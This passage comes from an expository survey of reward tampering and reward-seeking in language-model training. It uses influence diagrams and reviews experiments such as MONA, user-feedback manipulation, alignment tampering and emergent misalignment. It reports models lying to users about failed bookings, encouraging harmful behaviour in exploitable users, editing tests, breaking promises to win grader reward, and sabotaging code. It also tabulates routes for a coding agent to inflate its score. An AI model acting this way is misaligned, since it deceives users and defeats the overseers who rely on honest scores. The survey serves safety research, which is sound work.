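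| Agents become better at planning | They tamper more, once they can do it securely | They may avoid tampering, because they foresee how it would change them | Long-term goals become more effective at earning reward |
| The agent no longer receives rewards | It can't check its beliefs about where reward comes from | The behaviour that training reinforced continues | A reward-seeker probably acts as if it might still be in training |

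Making a model choose between reward and the completed task is the most direct test, because it separates two things that usually go together in training. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a version in which developers credibly offer a model high reward for harmful or unproductive behaviour. A reward-seeker would accept even if it knew that the developers would then try to train the tendency away. But refusal would be ambiguous, since both a schemer and a model that follows its instructions might refuse.

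Ordinary reward hacking is weaker evidence that a model seeks reward. A coding model that writes the expected answers into its program, instead of solving the problem, may be seeking reward, or it may have learned only to pass tests. In the second case, it might ignore an easy opportunity to rewrite the score.

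## Diagrams of language-model training and agent environments, 2024–2026

Whether training gives a coding model an incentive to rewrite its score depends on how developers compute the score and which of the model's actions they credit for it. Both differ between the main methods of training language models, so each method needs its own diagram. The three main diagrams below are illustrations based on how such training generally works. Published diagrams that partly overlap with them appear alongside, labeled with the titles of their papers.

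### What counts as one decision

A language model writes its text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

An analyst can therefore put the decision node in several places.

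| Decision node | When it fits | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| One token | The algorithm estimates a value for each token | Later tokens become ordinary nodes with fixed rules |
| One response | Each finished response gets one score | Effects on later turns of the conversation |
| One episode | The reward arrives after many commands | Which command earned the reward |
| The whole policy | Developers compare or inspect whole models | Everything that happens within an episode |

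*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that most training of language models on human feedback involves single-step decisions, so the decision node is usually one response. The utility node is the number the algorithm uses to reinforce that response. Other things developers may care about belong among the chance nodes.

### A frozen reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to turn a model that predicts text into an assistant. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT. The developers first fine-tuned the model on instructions. They then trained a reward model, itself a language model, to predict which of two responses people would prefer. Finally, they used PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, to train the assistant to get high scores from the reward model.

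Suppose the reward model stays frozen during that last step. The diagram has a decision node $Y$ for the response, with a dotted arrow from the prompt. The response affects its own quality $Q$ and its style $F$, such as its length or confident tone, and both affect the reward $R$. The reward model's parameters $\Theta$ also have an arrow into $R$. They come from people's earlier comparisons $D$, which depend on what people want, $\Theta_*$:

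$$Y \to Q \to R, \qquad Y \to F \to R, \qquad \Theta_* \to D \to \Theta \to R.$$

No path leads from the response to $\Theta$ or $D$, so the model has no instrumental control incentive on either, even if each token is treated as a separate decision. But the response can still affect $R$ through the reward model's inputs. A model that pads its answers is exploiting a flaw in the reward model, while one that reports running a check it never ran comes closer to reward-input tampering, because it gives the reward model false information about the world. The graph is the same in both cases. The main unknown is how strongly each feature of the text affects $R$, because nobody wrote that rule by hand.

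Developers usually subtract a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from the model they started with, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The policy that maximises reward minus penalty is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

In an invented example, the starting model gives a plain answer 90% of the time and a padded one 10% of the time, and the reward model scores them 1 and 2. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy pads 23% of its answers. With $\beta = 0.2$, it pads 94%. The penalty reduces the effect of the incentive without removing the path. It also limits reward hacking, which gets worse as the model's text becomes less like the text the reward model learned from.

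*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contains a published graph of the same problem:

$$D \to X \to \hat Y \leftarrow U \to Y.$$

In this notation, $D$ is the response, $X$ its surface features, $\hat Y$ the reward model's estimate, $Y$ the true preference and $U$ the unobserved aspects of preference. The graph is causal and has no decision or utility nodes. If $D$ is treated as the decision and $\hat Y$ as the utility, the path test shows an incentive on the surface features and none on the true preference. However, the graph has no path from the response to $Y$, so no response could please people more than another. That fits the extreme case where the model improves only its style, but a diagram of ordinary training also needs a path through quality.

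Causal reward modelling, as in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), tries to stop the reward model from responding to spurious features such as length. It doesn't analyse the incentives of the language model trained with that reward model.

Freezing the reward model also risks reward lock-in. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a therapy chatbot keeps encouraging a user's unhealthy thought patterns because he endorsed them when the reward model was trained.

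### When the user supplies the reward

If a person rates each conversation as it ends, the response can change the rater as well as the text being rated. The modeller then has to specify in the utility node whose judgement counts, and from what moment. In standard RLHF, people compare finished responses, so they judge in the state of mind they have after reading them. Carroll and colleagues therefore liken standard RLHF to an objective that scores everything by the person's final wishes.

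Scoring a system by the user's final wishes can let it benefit from influencing him sooner. In the earlier example of Bob, a system that scored each step by his wishes at the time needed more than two steps to benefit from turning him into a conspiracy theorist. A system that uses his final wishes benefits after one step, because the wishes Bob has after his conversion determine the score.

Shortening the system's horizon therefore doesn't reliably protect Bob. Carroll and colleagues distinguish three effects of a longer horizon. It makes slower kinds of influence possible, gives influence more time to increase reward, and makes the system account for later losses that a short-sighted system would ignore. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now but disillusions the user later, so only a system with a longer horizon has a reason to avoid it. They also prove that, in a simple class of models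 with one irreversible change of preferences, a long enough horizon always creates an incentive for influence if the average reward after the change can exceed the best average available without it.

Two of the same researchers also worked on an experiment with language models later that year. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In each round, the newest model held conversations with these users and was then trained on the conversations rated highest and lowest.

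In one setting, a user asks the assistant to book a trip, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. It learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of travelling. As an influence diagram, this has the path

$$\text{response} \to \text{user's belief about the booking} \to \text{rating},$$

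and no arrow from the tool's error message to the user. The missing arrow is what makes the lie profitable. In a therapy setting, the model learned to encourage violence or drug use when users wanted to hear that.

Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful responses could win their approval. The model learned to encourage those users and to behave well with the rest. As a hypothetical example of why so few are enough, suppose gameable users give 1 for encouragement and 0 for sound advice, and everyone else does the reverse. Sound advice for everyone earns 0.98 on average and encouragement for everyone earns 0.02, but a model that can tell the groups apart can earn 1. The model can tell them apart because it sees the user's description before responding, which the dotted arrow represents, so the relevant property is a response incentive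 on the user's character. Paid annotators are harder to target because the model usually knows nothing about the individual who will rate it.

The remedies worked only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety data had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another model labeled harmful stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but it then learned to discourage users from booking, which also earned good ratings.

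All of this happened in conversations of one or two turns, so the model didn't have to plan for a later round of training. Experiments with up to ten turns were unstable and did not produce much more harm. The users were simulated, and the researchers consider their behaviour realistic only for certain minorities of real users. The results show that training can find these routes when they exist, but not how common the routes are.

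### Repeated rounds of preference data

Developers can also retrain the reward model on people's comparisons of the newer assistant's responses, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* describes. With subscripts for the rounds, this adds the path

$$Y_1 \to D_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2.$$

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) includes a diagram of reward modelling that has the same path within a single episode. The version with separate training rounds is constructed rather than taken from that paper.

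A response in round 1 can now change the next reward model, but this creates an incentive only if training credits the response with $R_2$. Suppose plain responses earn 1 in each round, while "seeded" ones earn 0.9 in round 1 but change the next reward model so that responses earn 1.5 in round 2. An algorithm that separately maximises each round's reward selects plain responses. If developers instead ran many two-round processes and kept the one with the highest total reward, they would select seeded responses, which total 2.4 compared with 2 for plain ones. The diagram's decision would then be the whole policy, and its utility would be the total reward over both rounds.

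Credit can also spread further than one would expect from the algorithm. Carroll and colleagues analyse a recommender that always picks the video with the longest predicted viewing session. Each choice looks short-sighted because the system never plans its next recommendation, but developers keep retraining the predictor on data from the latest version.

In a hypothetical session of two videos, a viewer who starts with a news report watches for 10 minutes in total. A viewer who starts with a cliffhanger watches it for 3 minutes, then stays for 10 more if the sequel follows or 2 more if something else does. While the system picks the second video at random, starting with a cliffhanger yields 9 minutes on average, so the system learns to start with the news. From the same data, it also learns to follow a cliffhanger with its sequel. As long as it still starts a few sessions with cliffhangers,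 the next round of data will include these 13-minute sessions, and it will switch to starting with cliffhangers.

Carroll and colleagues prove that this kind of retraining converges on the best long-term policy if the predictions are accurate enough. Its effective horizon is the longest period that the predicted metric covers. For example, if developers retrained a system every week to maximise how many users stay for months, credit would cross from one training round to the next. Accurate predictions are hard in practice, and real users change, so the argument gives a limit that a working recommender may not reach.

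### Skewed feedback without an incentive

The path through the preference data can also amplify a behaviour when nothing rewards the model for using that path. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to respond to prompts containing "can you" with either good responses that mention "AI" or poor ones that don't, so that quality was linked with an irrelevant keyword.

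They sampled four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, and GPT-4.1 ranked them by helpfulness and harmlessness. The best and worst of each four became a training pair. In 41.21% of pairs, only the preferred response contained the keyword "AI", and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. With human judges, the figures were 36.05% and 1.31%. When GPT-4.1 compared responses with otherwise similar content, though, it preferred the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time. But a comparison records only which response is better, not why, and the reward model trained on these pairs preferred the version with "AI" in 76.9% of similar tests.

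| Experiment | Responses that mention "AI" before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the preferences, with PPO or a related method | 19.4% | 100% |
| Picking the best of 16 responses instead of training | 20% | 60% |
| Best of 16, with the habit present for all prompts | 45.4% | 97.2% |
| Best of 16, with only a slight difference in quality | 11.0% | 33.2% |
| A fresh Qwen3-4B, trained with the skewed reward model | 10.0% | 21.4% |
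| A fresh Llama-3.2-3B, trained with the skewed reward model | 11.0% | 15.0% |

Picking the best of 16 responses did not increase the keyword's frequency when the two kinds of response were equally good. When they differed in quality, it amplified all nine other biases that Hahm and colleagues tested, including sexism, promotion of Nike and a drive for self-preservation.

The model that wrote the first responses had learned its habit by imitation. That training had no reward, so its diagram has no utility node that a skewed dataset could have increased. During the later PPO training, mentioning "AI" raises the model's score, so the model has an incentive to do it, but it still has no incentive to influence the next dataset. Hahm and colleagues similarly distinguish alignment tampering from reward tampering, because in alignment tampering the model influences the reward function without doing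 so to maximise reward. The skew in the dataset is a side effect, like the wiping of the log file by a tampering agent.

The experiments also separate two causes of the bias. The fresh models had no such habit, so their bias came from the reward model. In another test, four independent reward models preferred responses without the keyword when the content was otherwise similar. Selecting the responses they scored highest still made the keyword more common, because the model that wrote the responses used it in its best ones. Protecting the reward model from the assistant's data would therefore solve only part of the problem.

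Retraining the reward model each round helped, but slowly. By the fifth round the bias had mostly stopped growing, because both responses in most new pairs contained the keyword, so the comparison no longer favoured it. Response quality also improved more slowly in that round. The researchers planted the habit, and it is an open question whether ordinary training produces such links between quality and bias.

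### A coding agent in a sandbox

A coding agent runs many commands in a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment. It can read the task, edit files, run tests and read logs, and a grader then computes the reward. In this constructed diagram, each command $A_t$ can affect the program, the test files, the logs, the grader's code and any closing message. The intended path runs from the commands through the program and its test results to the reward.

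Developers can cut the other paths near the start by isolating a variable from the agent's commands, or near the end by removing that variable from the objective.

| Route to a higher reward | Removed by isolation | Removed by the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the tests | Make the test files read-only | Score the program with a separate copy of the tests |
| Edit the grader's code | Run the grader on a machine the agent can't reach | Score with a copy saved before the episode |
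| Write "all tests passed" in the log | Let only the test program write to the log | Ignore the log and run the tests again |
| Mislead a grading model in the closing message | Impossible if the agent has to write the message | Don't show the grader the message |
| Write a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers | Impossible, since the agent has to write the program | No arrow to remove, though unseen tests make the trick less useful |

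If the reward comes from a separate copy of the tests, the agent may still edit the ones in its sandbox, but doing so does not increase its reward. This method also needs some isolation, because the agent must not be able to access the copy.

The diagram usually treats the whole episode as one decision, because the reward arrives at the end and training credits every command with it. An early edit to a test file then earns credit for a reward that arrives many commands later. If an algorithm credited each command only with immediate approval, as MONA does, the diagram would need one decision node per command and would lose the paths from each command to later rewards. If developers also test the model elsewhere before letting it act, the decision node has to be the whole policy, as in the case of the supervisor that simulates the agent.

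The unknown arrows are mostly accidental. The sandbox and grader may share a cache, a program left running may slow the grader until it times out, or the agent may be able to work out the hidden tests from error messages.

*Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2025) includes a smaller diagram of a coding agent that receives a script and decides whether to run or reject it. Utility nodes represent helpfulness and safety. The diagram describes what the agent ought to weigh, and has no grader or training reward.

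An experiment can check whether a route affects an agent's behaviour. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) describes a benchmark that conveys most of the incentives through documents, logs, schedules and working controls in the workspace, instead of stating them in the prompt. In one pair of conditions, the agent has permission to take an action in both, but the action helps with its task in only one. If the agent takes the action more often in that condition, the action's usefulness is influencing the choice. Because the benchmark tests a trained model, it can't establish which incentives were present in training.

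### Whether the diagrams match real training

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists three sources for a causal diagram: a standard template, prior knowledge, or an algorithm that learns the structure. Developers have good prior knowledge of the parts they programmed, such as which files the grader reads. They know less about how a model's responses change people, or what an agent can reach through a network.

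When an analyst isn't sure whether an arrow exists, it is safer to draw it. Adding arrows can create directed paths but can't remove them, so if the test finds no incentive in the fuller diagram, it will find none in the sparser one. But a very cautious diagram connects nearly everything, so the test can rule out almost no incentives. An analyst can also draw a direct arrow in place of an unknown route from the agent's actions to the reward, but then can't analyze any variable along that route that has no node.

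Training can also change the causal structure. An agent that saves a script in one episode and finds it in the next has created a path that no diagram of a single episode shows. Developers also add a path when they notice a trick and repair the grader, because the agent's behaviour has then influenced the next reward function, as in the repeated rounds described earlier. As in that case, the agent has an incentive to hide the trick from the developers only if training credits it with rewards earned after the repair.

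Most large training runs have many graders. One episode's reward may combine test results, a model's opinion of the code and a penalty for length:

$$R = w_1 G_1 + w_2 G_2 - w_3 L.$$

A path through any of these terms is enough to create an incentive to tamper, and securing one grader may make another a more attractive target. The same policy may train in thousands of environments and be able to alter the grader in only a few. If the agent can recognise those few, it can tamper there and work honestly everywhere else, much as the chatbot singled out 2% of its users. A single diagram of the typical environment would miss this, so the analyst needs to add a node representing which environment the agent is in and decide whether to draw a dotted arrow from it to the agent's decision.

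### Joining small diagrams into large ones

A single graph of a whole training process quickly becomes unmanageable. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) proposes a way to build large models out of smaller ones. It extends structural causal influence models to allow constraints on decisions, such as a spending limit, and open inputs, which are variables for which the model gives neither a rule nor a probability distribution. Two models can then join at shared variables, called the bridge. A structural causal decision process repeats such a model over time, with a discount factor that may vary.

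Their examples come from economics. A consumer decides how much to spend this year and next. If only savings connect the two years, savings are the bridge. An analyst can work out the best plan for next year at each level of savings, then use those results to choose this year's spending. But if high spending this year also makes the consumer harder to satisfy next year, the bridge must include this year's spending.

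This shortcut works if the later utility is independent of the bridge once the later decision and the information available to it are known. With 1,000 possible policies in each stage and 10 possible values for the bridge, solving the stages in turn takes about 11,000 evaluations, while checking every combination takes a million.

In repeated RLHF, the bridge between rounds needs to include both the new reward model and the assistant's own weights, which carry its habits into the next round. The alignment-tampering experiments show why the reward model alone is not enough. The consumer's bridge similarly needs both savings and past spending. This application is an extrapolation, since Benthall and Lujan don't model language-model training. Their framework covers one agent and is about building and solving models, so it doesn't supply the missing path test for several decisions.

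### Language models that draw their own diagrams

The paper with the coding-agent diagram uses a method called causal influence prompting, in which a language model reads its task and builds an influence diagram by calling functions based on the PyCID library. A checker looks for errors such as cycles. The program then adds a written version of the diagram to the agent's prompt, with an instruction to consider the consequences before acting. The model can revise the diagram after each step.

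In a benchmark of phone tasks, a GPT-4o agent using this method refused 80% of the risky ones, 54 percentage points more than with an earlier safety prompt. Without the revisions it refused 37.1%, because many of the risks appeared partway through a task. For instance, a user asks the agent to follow a friend's suggestion, and the text messages turn out to be about planning a theft. In a benchmark of harmful code, where the danger is usually visible from the start, the revisions made almost no difference (46.9% against 46.4%). The method roughly tripled the cost of each action, and some agents completed fewer harmless phone tasks, mainly because they asked for the user's consent.

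These results support using diagrams to prompt careful thinking. They provide little evidence that the diagrams are accurate, because Hahm, Jin and colleagues measured how the agents behaved, and the checker tests only whether a graph is well formed. The model also chooses the utility nodes, with labels such as "Privacy Violation", so a path to one of them shows a consequence the agent should consider rather than an incentive its training created. Instructions that attackers hid in messages or posts sometimes led Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-72B to add incorrect nodes to their diagrams.

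## Tests of the predictions on trained models, 2025–2026

Researchers can test a diagram's prediction by training the same model twice, with and without a particular path from its actions to its reward. *MONA*, by a team at Google DeepMind, reports the most direct experiment of this kind. Its method is called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval.

### Cutting off credit for later rewards

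MONA credits an action $a_i$ only with

$$r^I_i + r^A_i,$$

where $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways whose point the overseer can see.

Let $s_i$ be the state that the action produces and $T$ the last step. By Theorem 3.1, an ordinary agent has a control incentive on every state from $s_i$ to $s_T$ and every reward from $r_i$ to $r_T$, while a MONA agent has one only on $s_i$, $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$. Under MONA, the action still affects later states and rewards, but those rewards are not utility nodes for this decision. The MONA agent still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of its action.

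In each experiment, the researchers used the same rewards for both kinds of training and varied only whether an early action got credit for later rewards. Two of the experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, in two-step episodes.

In the first, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A second copy of Gemini scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's reward was the fraction of the model's own tests it passed, minus 0.002 per character of code. Easy tests therefore made this reward easier to get, along the causal path from the first action through the tests to the program's reward.

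After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model was exploiting this. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. Its program returned the input unchanged. Returning `A` instead of `sorted(A)` also saved eight characters, which added 0.016 to the reward. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list.

In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The correct answer matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and the applicant's nationality 100% of the time, but the designers didn't want the model to use nationality. A decision scored 1 if it matched the answer and −1 if it didn't, so the best possible average without using nationality was $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. The ordinary model exceeded this by making its summaries more negative for one nationality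 than for the other, without naming either nationality.

The third experiment was a gridworld with two boxes and a hole. The agent gets 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. Suppose the honest plan of pushing in one box takes 5 steps and the blocking plan takes 15. The honest plan earns 0.95 and the blocking plan earns 1.85. The designers count the second box as −1, so by their measure the blocking plan is worth −0.15.

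| Experiment | Repeats of each method | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and code | 10 | Higher measured reward, poor programs by separate tests | Lower measured reward, much better programs |
| Loan decisions | 5 | Average above 0.4, using nationality | Average near 0.4, without using nationality |
| Blocked camera, with PPO | 10 | Blocks the camera and pushes in both boxes | Pushes in one box |

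To check why the ordinary model did so well in the loan experiment, the researchers changed the nationality on each application and kept everything else the same, including the correct answer. The ordinary model's performance fell sharply but the MONA model's didn't change, so only the ordinary model's decisions depended on nationality.

Differences in exploration don't seem to explain these results, although a model can't learn a trick it never tries. In the programming task, both kinds of model tried the trick during training. In the gridworld, the researchers also started MONA with a policy that always blocked the camera. It unlearned this in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch, which a shortage of opportunities to tamper can't explain.

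### Putting the path back

The researchers then restored a path to later outcomes while leaving the short horizon in place. In the loan task, they gave the model's summary to a frozen model, let that model make the decision, and used the result as the approval for the summary. Training still credited the summary only with $r^A_1$, but the diagram now had the path

$$a_1 \to \text{summary} \to \text{frozen model's decision} \to r^A_1.$$

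The first model again learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries. The frozen model responded to tone without any prior arrangement between the two, and the first model learned which tone to use.

The behaviour disappeared when the researchers removed the path and came back when they restored it by another route, which is strong evidence for the path analysis. The result also rules out the simpler explanation that any short-sighted model is safe. The basis for the overseer's approval matters as much as the horizon. For example, if the overseer uses a prediction market, traders may notice that a biased summary will earn a high reward and bid up its approval without anyone mentioning the bias.

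The researchers also tested whether the ordinary model's trick depended on both how it wrote the summaries and how it interpreted them. They compared its loan decisions with those of a frozen model reading the same summaries. Early in training, the frozen model did nearly as well, so the summaries mostly exploited tendencies it already had. Later the trained model did better, which suggests that it had learned to interpret the hints in its own summaries.

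### What the theorem leaves to the training

The path test is inconclusive for ordinary training, where a path only makes an incentive possible. An experiment in the team's appendix shows the difference. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each earned the difference between its price limit and what it paid. Each had the higher limit in half of the auctions. With credit for the whole series, they could have earned more by taking turns winning at a penny.

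The agents tried this, and their rewards rose. But they always went back to bidding up to their limits, which is also how agents trained on one auction at a time bid. The researchers suspect that the long episodes and simultaneous updates to several agents made learning difficult. The longer horizon made the strategy more profitable, but training still didn't settle on it, which doesn't contradict the theorem.

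Removing an incentive also does not guarantee good behaviour. A short-sighted agent may set up a long-term trick by accident if the first step happens to earn an immediate reward. In a small decision problem in the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead even collects a higher total (91) than one that looks two steps ahead (−91). A model may pursue tricks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged, because it learned goals elsewhere, for instance from the character its developers trained into it. MONA also does not prevent tricks that fit into a single step, such as writing a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer.

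The method can also make an agent less capable. In theory, approval from a perfect overseer doesn't reduce capability, because the policy that maximises it is also the best long-term policy. If approval is based on how an expert would continue, the resulting policy earns at least as much measured reward as the expert's. But an overseer who can't see the purpose of a strong move won't approve it. The researchers give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like a mistake to top players at the time.

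They measured part of this drawback in the gridworld by adding random errors to the approval. With large errors, the most short-sighted agents often failed to put any box in the hole. A longer horizon helped the agents do the task, but when it was too long, they blocked the camera again. When blocking the camera required more boxes, the agents could safely use a longer horizon. In a real task, designers wouldn't know how many steps the shortest way to tamper takes, so they would have to guess cautiously.

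The team doesn't recommend MONA for present systems. Its language-model tests used artificial tasks, and the team told Gemini to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. The gridworld code is public, but the language-model training used proprietary methods, so it would be difficult for anyone outside Google to replicate exactly.

These results best fit Mallen and Shlegeris's view of incentives as selection pressure. The two kinds of training reinforced different behaviour because they gave early actions credit for different things. Turner could accept all of this, since neither language-model experiment tested whether the model wanted reward. The model may have learned only to write easy tests or gloomy summaries.

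### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that seeks its grader's approval and one that tries to follow its developers' wishes behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told the two apart by changing what models believe about the grader. The researchers come from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

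They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and textbooks. For one copy, the documents said that OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy read the reverse. Neither copy received any reward for this training, and the documents never showed an AI system acting on anyone's preferences, so there was no behaviour to imitate. If $R$ is the share of later programs that use comprehensions, the measure is

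$$R(\text{grader likes them, users don't}) - R(\text{users like them, grader doesn't}).$$

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader more than the users.

The researchers included the second party because of a problem in early trials. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favours comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must want to comply, and started using them. If the documents described only the grader, a model could likewise infer what users want from what the grader rewards. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because models sometimes recognised such statements as a test and chose the answer they thought the testers wanted.

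To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model's preference for the grader.

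They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during the run. Its preferences between the other parties changed much less, so it hadn't just become better at absorbing documents about preferences. The increase was clear on short Python tasks, but results on some other tasks were mixed.

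A harder test set honesty against finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could complete its programming task only by using it. The documents said either that the grader rewards completion and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. With about 300 attempts in each case, the model broke its promise this often:

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
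|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A similar pattern appeared in a second task, where the model had to falsify a report to succeed.

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so most of the change came from the documents about a grader that rewards honesty. After reading those, the model usually kept its promise and gave up the task, even though the leadership supposedly wanted it done. In favouring reward over the completed task, the model came close to what Turner called a reward optimiser.

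The result is therefore evidence against Turner's expectation that ordinary training doesn't produce reward-seeking, at least for language models. It is weaker evidence for Cohen's prediction that an advanced agent will look for ways to control its reward, because Højmark and colleagues didn't offer the model any control over the grader. They also count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other goal, so the experiment can't distinguish Mallen and Shlegeris's reward-seeker from their schemer.

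In terms of the diagrams, the experiment varied the model's belief about how its actions affect the grader's score and left the actual training reward unchanged. The retraining experiment proposed for the gridworld tile would instead change the reward and let training find a new policy. In this experiment, the model adapted its policy when it believed the reward rule had changed, without receiving any reward under the new rule. By the definition in *Discovering Agents*, that makes the trained model itself look like an agent, at least in this respect, and not just the product of one.

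The evidence is limited to one training run and mostly short tasks. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint more honest, probably because they mentioned honesty so often, so they did more than change one belief. The researchers also had to adjust the documents and training repeatedly before the method worked. If the method found no reward-seeking in a new model, they would have trouble telling whether the model lacked the tendency or the documents had failed.

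### Models that learned to edit their tests

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks. The reward depended only on whether the unit tests passed, and both models learned to edit the test files.

The invented documents covered only coding style, not test files. After training on them, the model based on gpt-oss-120b followed the coding style the grader supposedly preferred far more than the original did. Its average gap on comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. For a model based on Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 to 15 points. Redwood had independently judged that the training had a stronger effect on the gpt-oss-120b model.

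The models apparently learned something broader than a habit of editing tests, which fits the predictions of Cohen and of Mallen and Shlegeris for models whose training has rewarded tampering. But the comparison is between models before and after training. To find out how much of the change came from being able to edit the tests, researchers would also need to train a model on the same tasks with the test files locked. The o3 results suggest that reinforcement learning can increase the gap even when nobody intends to teach a model to cheat.

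Some evidence also comes from models' internal representations. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents environments differently depending on how easy they are to exploit, and that this difference grew during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's representation of a grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. Suppressing the representation is an intervention on a node inside the model, and no diagram of the training process contains such a node. A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, cautions that such findings concern awareness of graders and don't directly measure reward-seeking.

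### One incentive, two kinds of generalisation

Before anyone measured reward-seeking this way, Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) tested whether a model rewarded for a mild fault, such as telling users what they want to hear, might go on to tamper with its own reward. It showed that rewarding sycophancy could lead to such tampering, though in environments that the researchers had built for the purpose.

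In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) taught a pretrained model about possible hacks, through invented documents or hints in the prompt, and then trained it on a selection of real coding environments from Anthropic's training. The model learned to hack. It also began to reason about malicious goals, cooperate with people who had harmful aims, and attempt sabotage when it worked as a coding agent, including on the code for the paper itself. According to Anthropic's summary, quoted in the commentary *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, these behaviours appeared exactly when the model learned to hack.

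The hints changed which actions the model was likely to try but not the reward for any action, so the diagram is the same with or without them. This supports Turner's point that an incentive has little effect until a model explores the behaviour. It doesn't show how soon the model would have found the hacks without the hints.

The other behaviours, such as sabotaging a research project, are harder to explain with a diagram. Training rewarded the model for passing tests, and sabotage did not help it pass them. A correct diagram of the training process would therefore show an incentive to hack the tests but none to sabotage the project.

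MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that if the training prompt presents hacking as acceptable, the model still learns to hack but doesn't develop the wider misbehaviour. The environments, the rewards and the paths between them stay the same, so the incentive remains, and one influence diagram fits two training runs that produced very different models. The runs differed in whether the model could conclude from being rewarded for a hack that it had got away with breaking the rules or that it had done as it was told.

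This remedy complements MONA, which changes the objective and isn't meant to affect how a model interprets its rewards. Højmark and colleagues describe the remedy as a partial fix and cite later work in which models trained this way still generalised badly.

### What cheating rates can and can't show

Most reports of cheating come from evaluations that did not vary a path or a belief. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, describes models from several developers that exploited bugs in scoring code instead of solving the task. It ruled out a simple misunderstanding because the models rejected such strategies when asked about them. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

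*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a check or altering a function used in the evaluation. One of Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest exploitation rate, 0%. In 72% of hacking cases, the model wrote out a justification in its reasoning, according to a passage from Thaman quoted in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026).

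These results fit the diagrams, which show a path to the score wherever an agent can reach the scoring code. But they would also fit a model that had picked up a few bad habits. Also, the score in an evaluation usually isn't a reward, because nobody trains the model on it, so a model that raises the score is carrying over some habit or motive from its training.

These observations do bear on the argument about exploration. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports that older systems usually found hacks by accident, while recent models reason about how they will be evaluated and plan hacks in several steps. In the earlier example, a policy that tampered once in a million episodes would probably never learn to tamper. This rarity offers less protection if a model can think of the hack before trying it. Cohen expected this of agents that plan, and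 the MIRI overview also reports that exploits are taking more steps.

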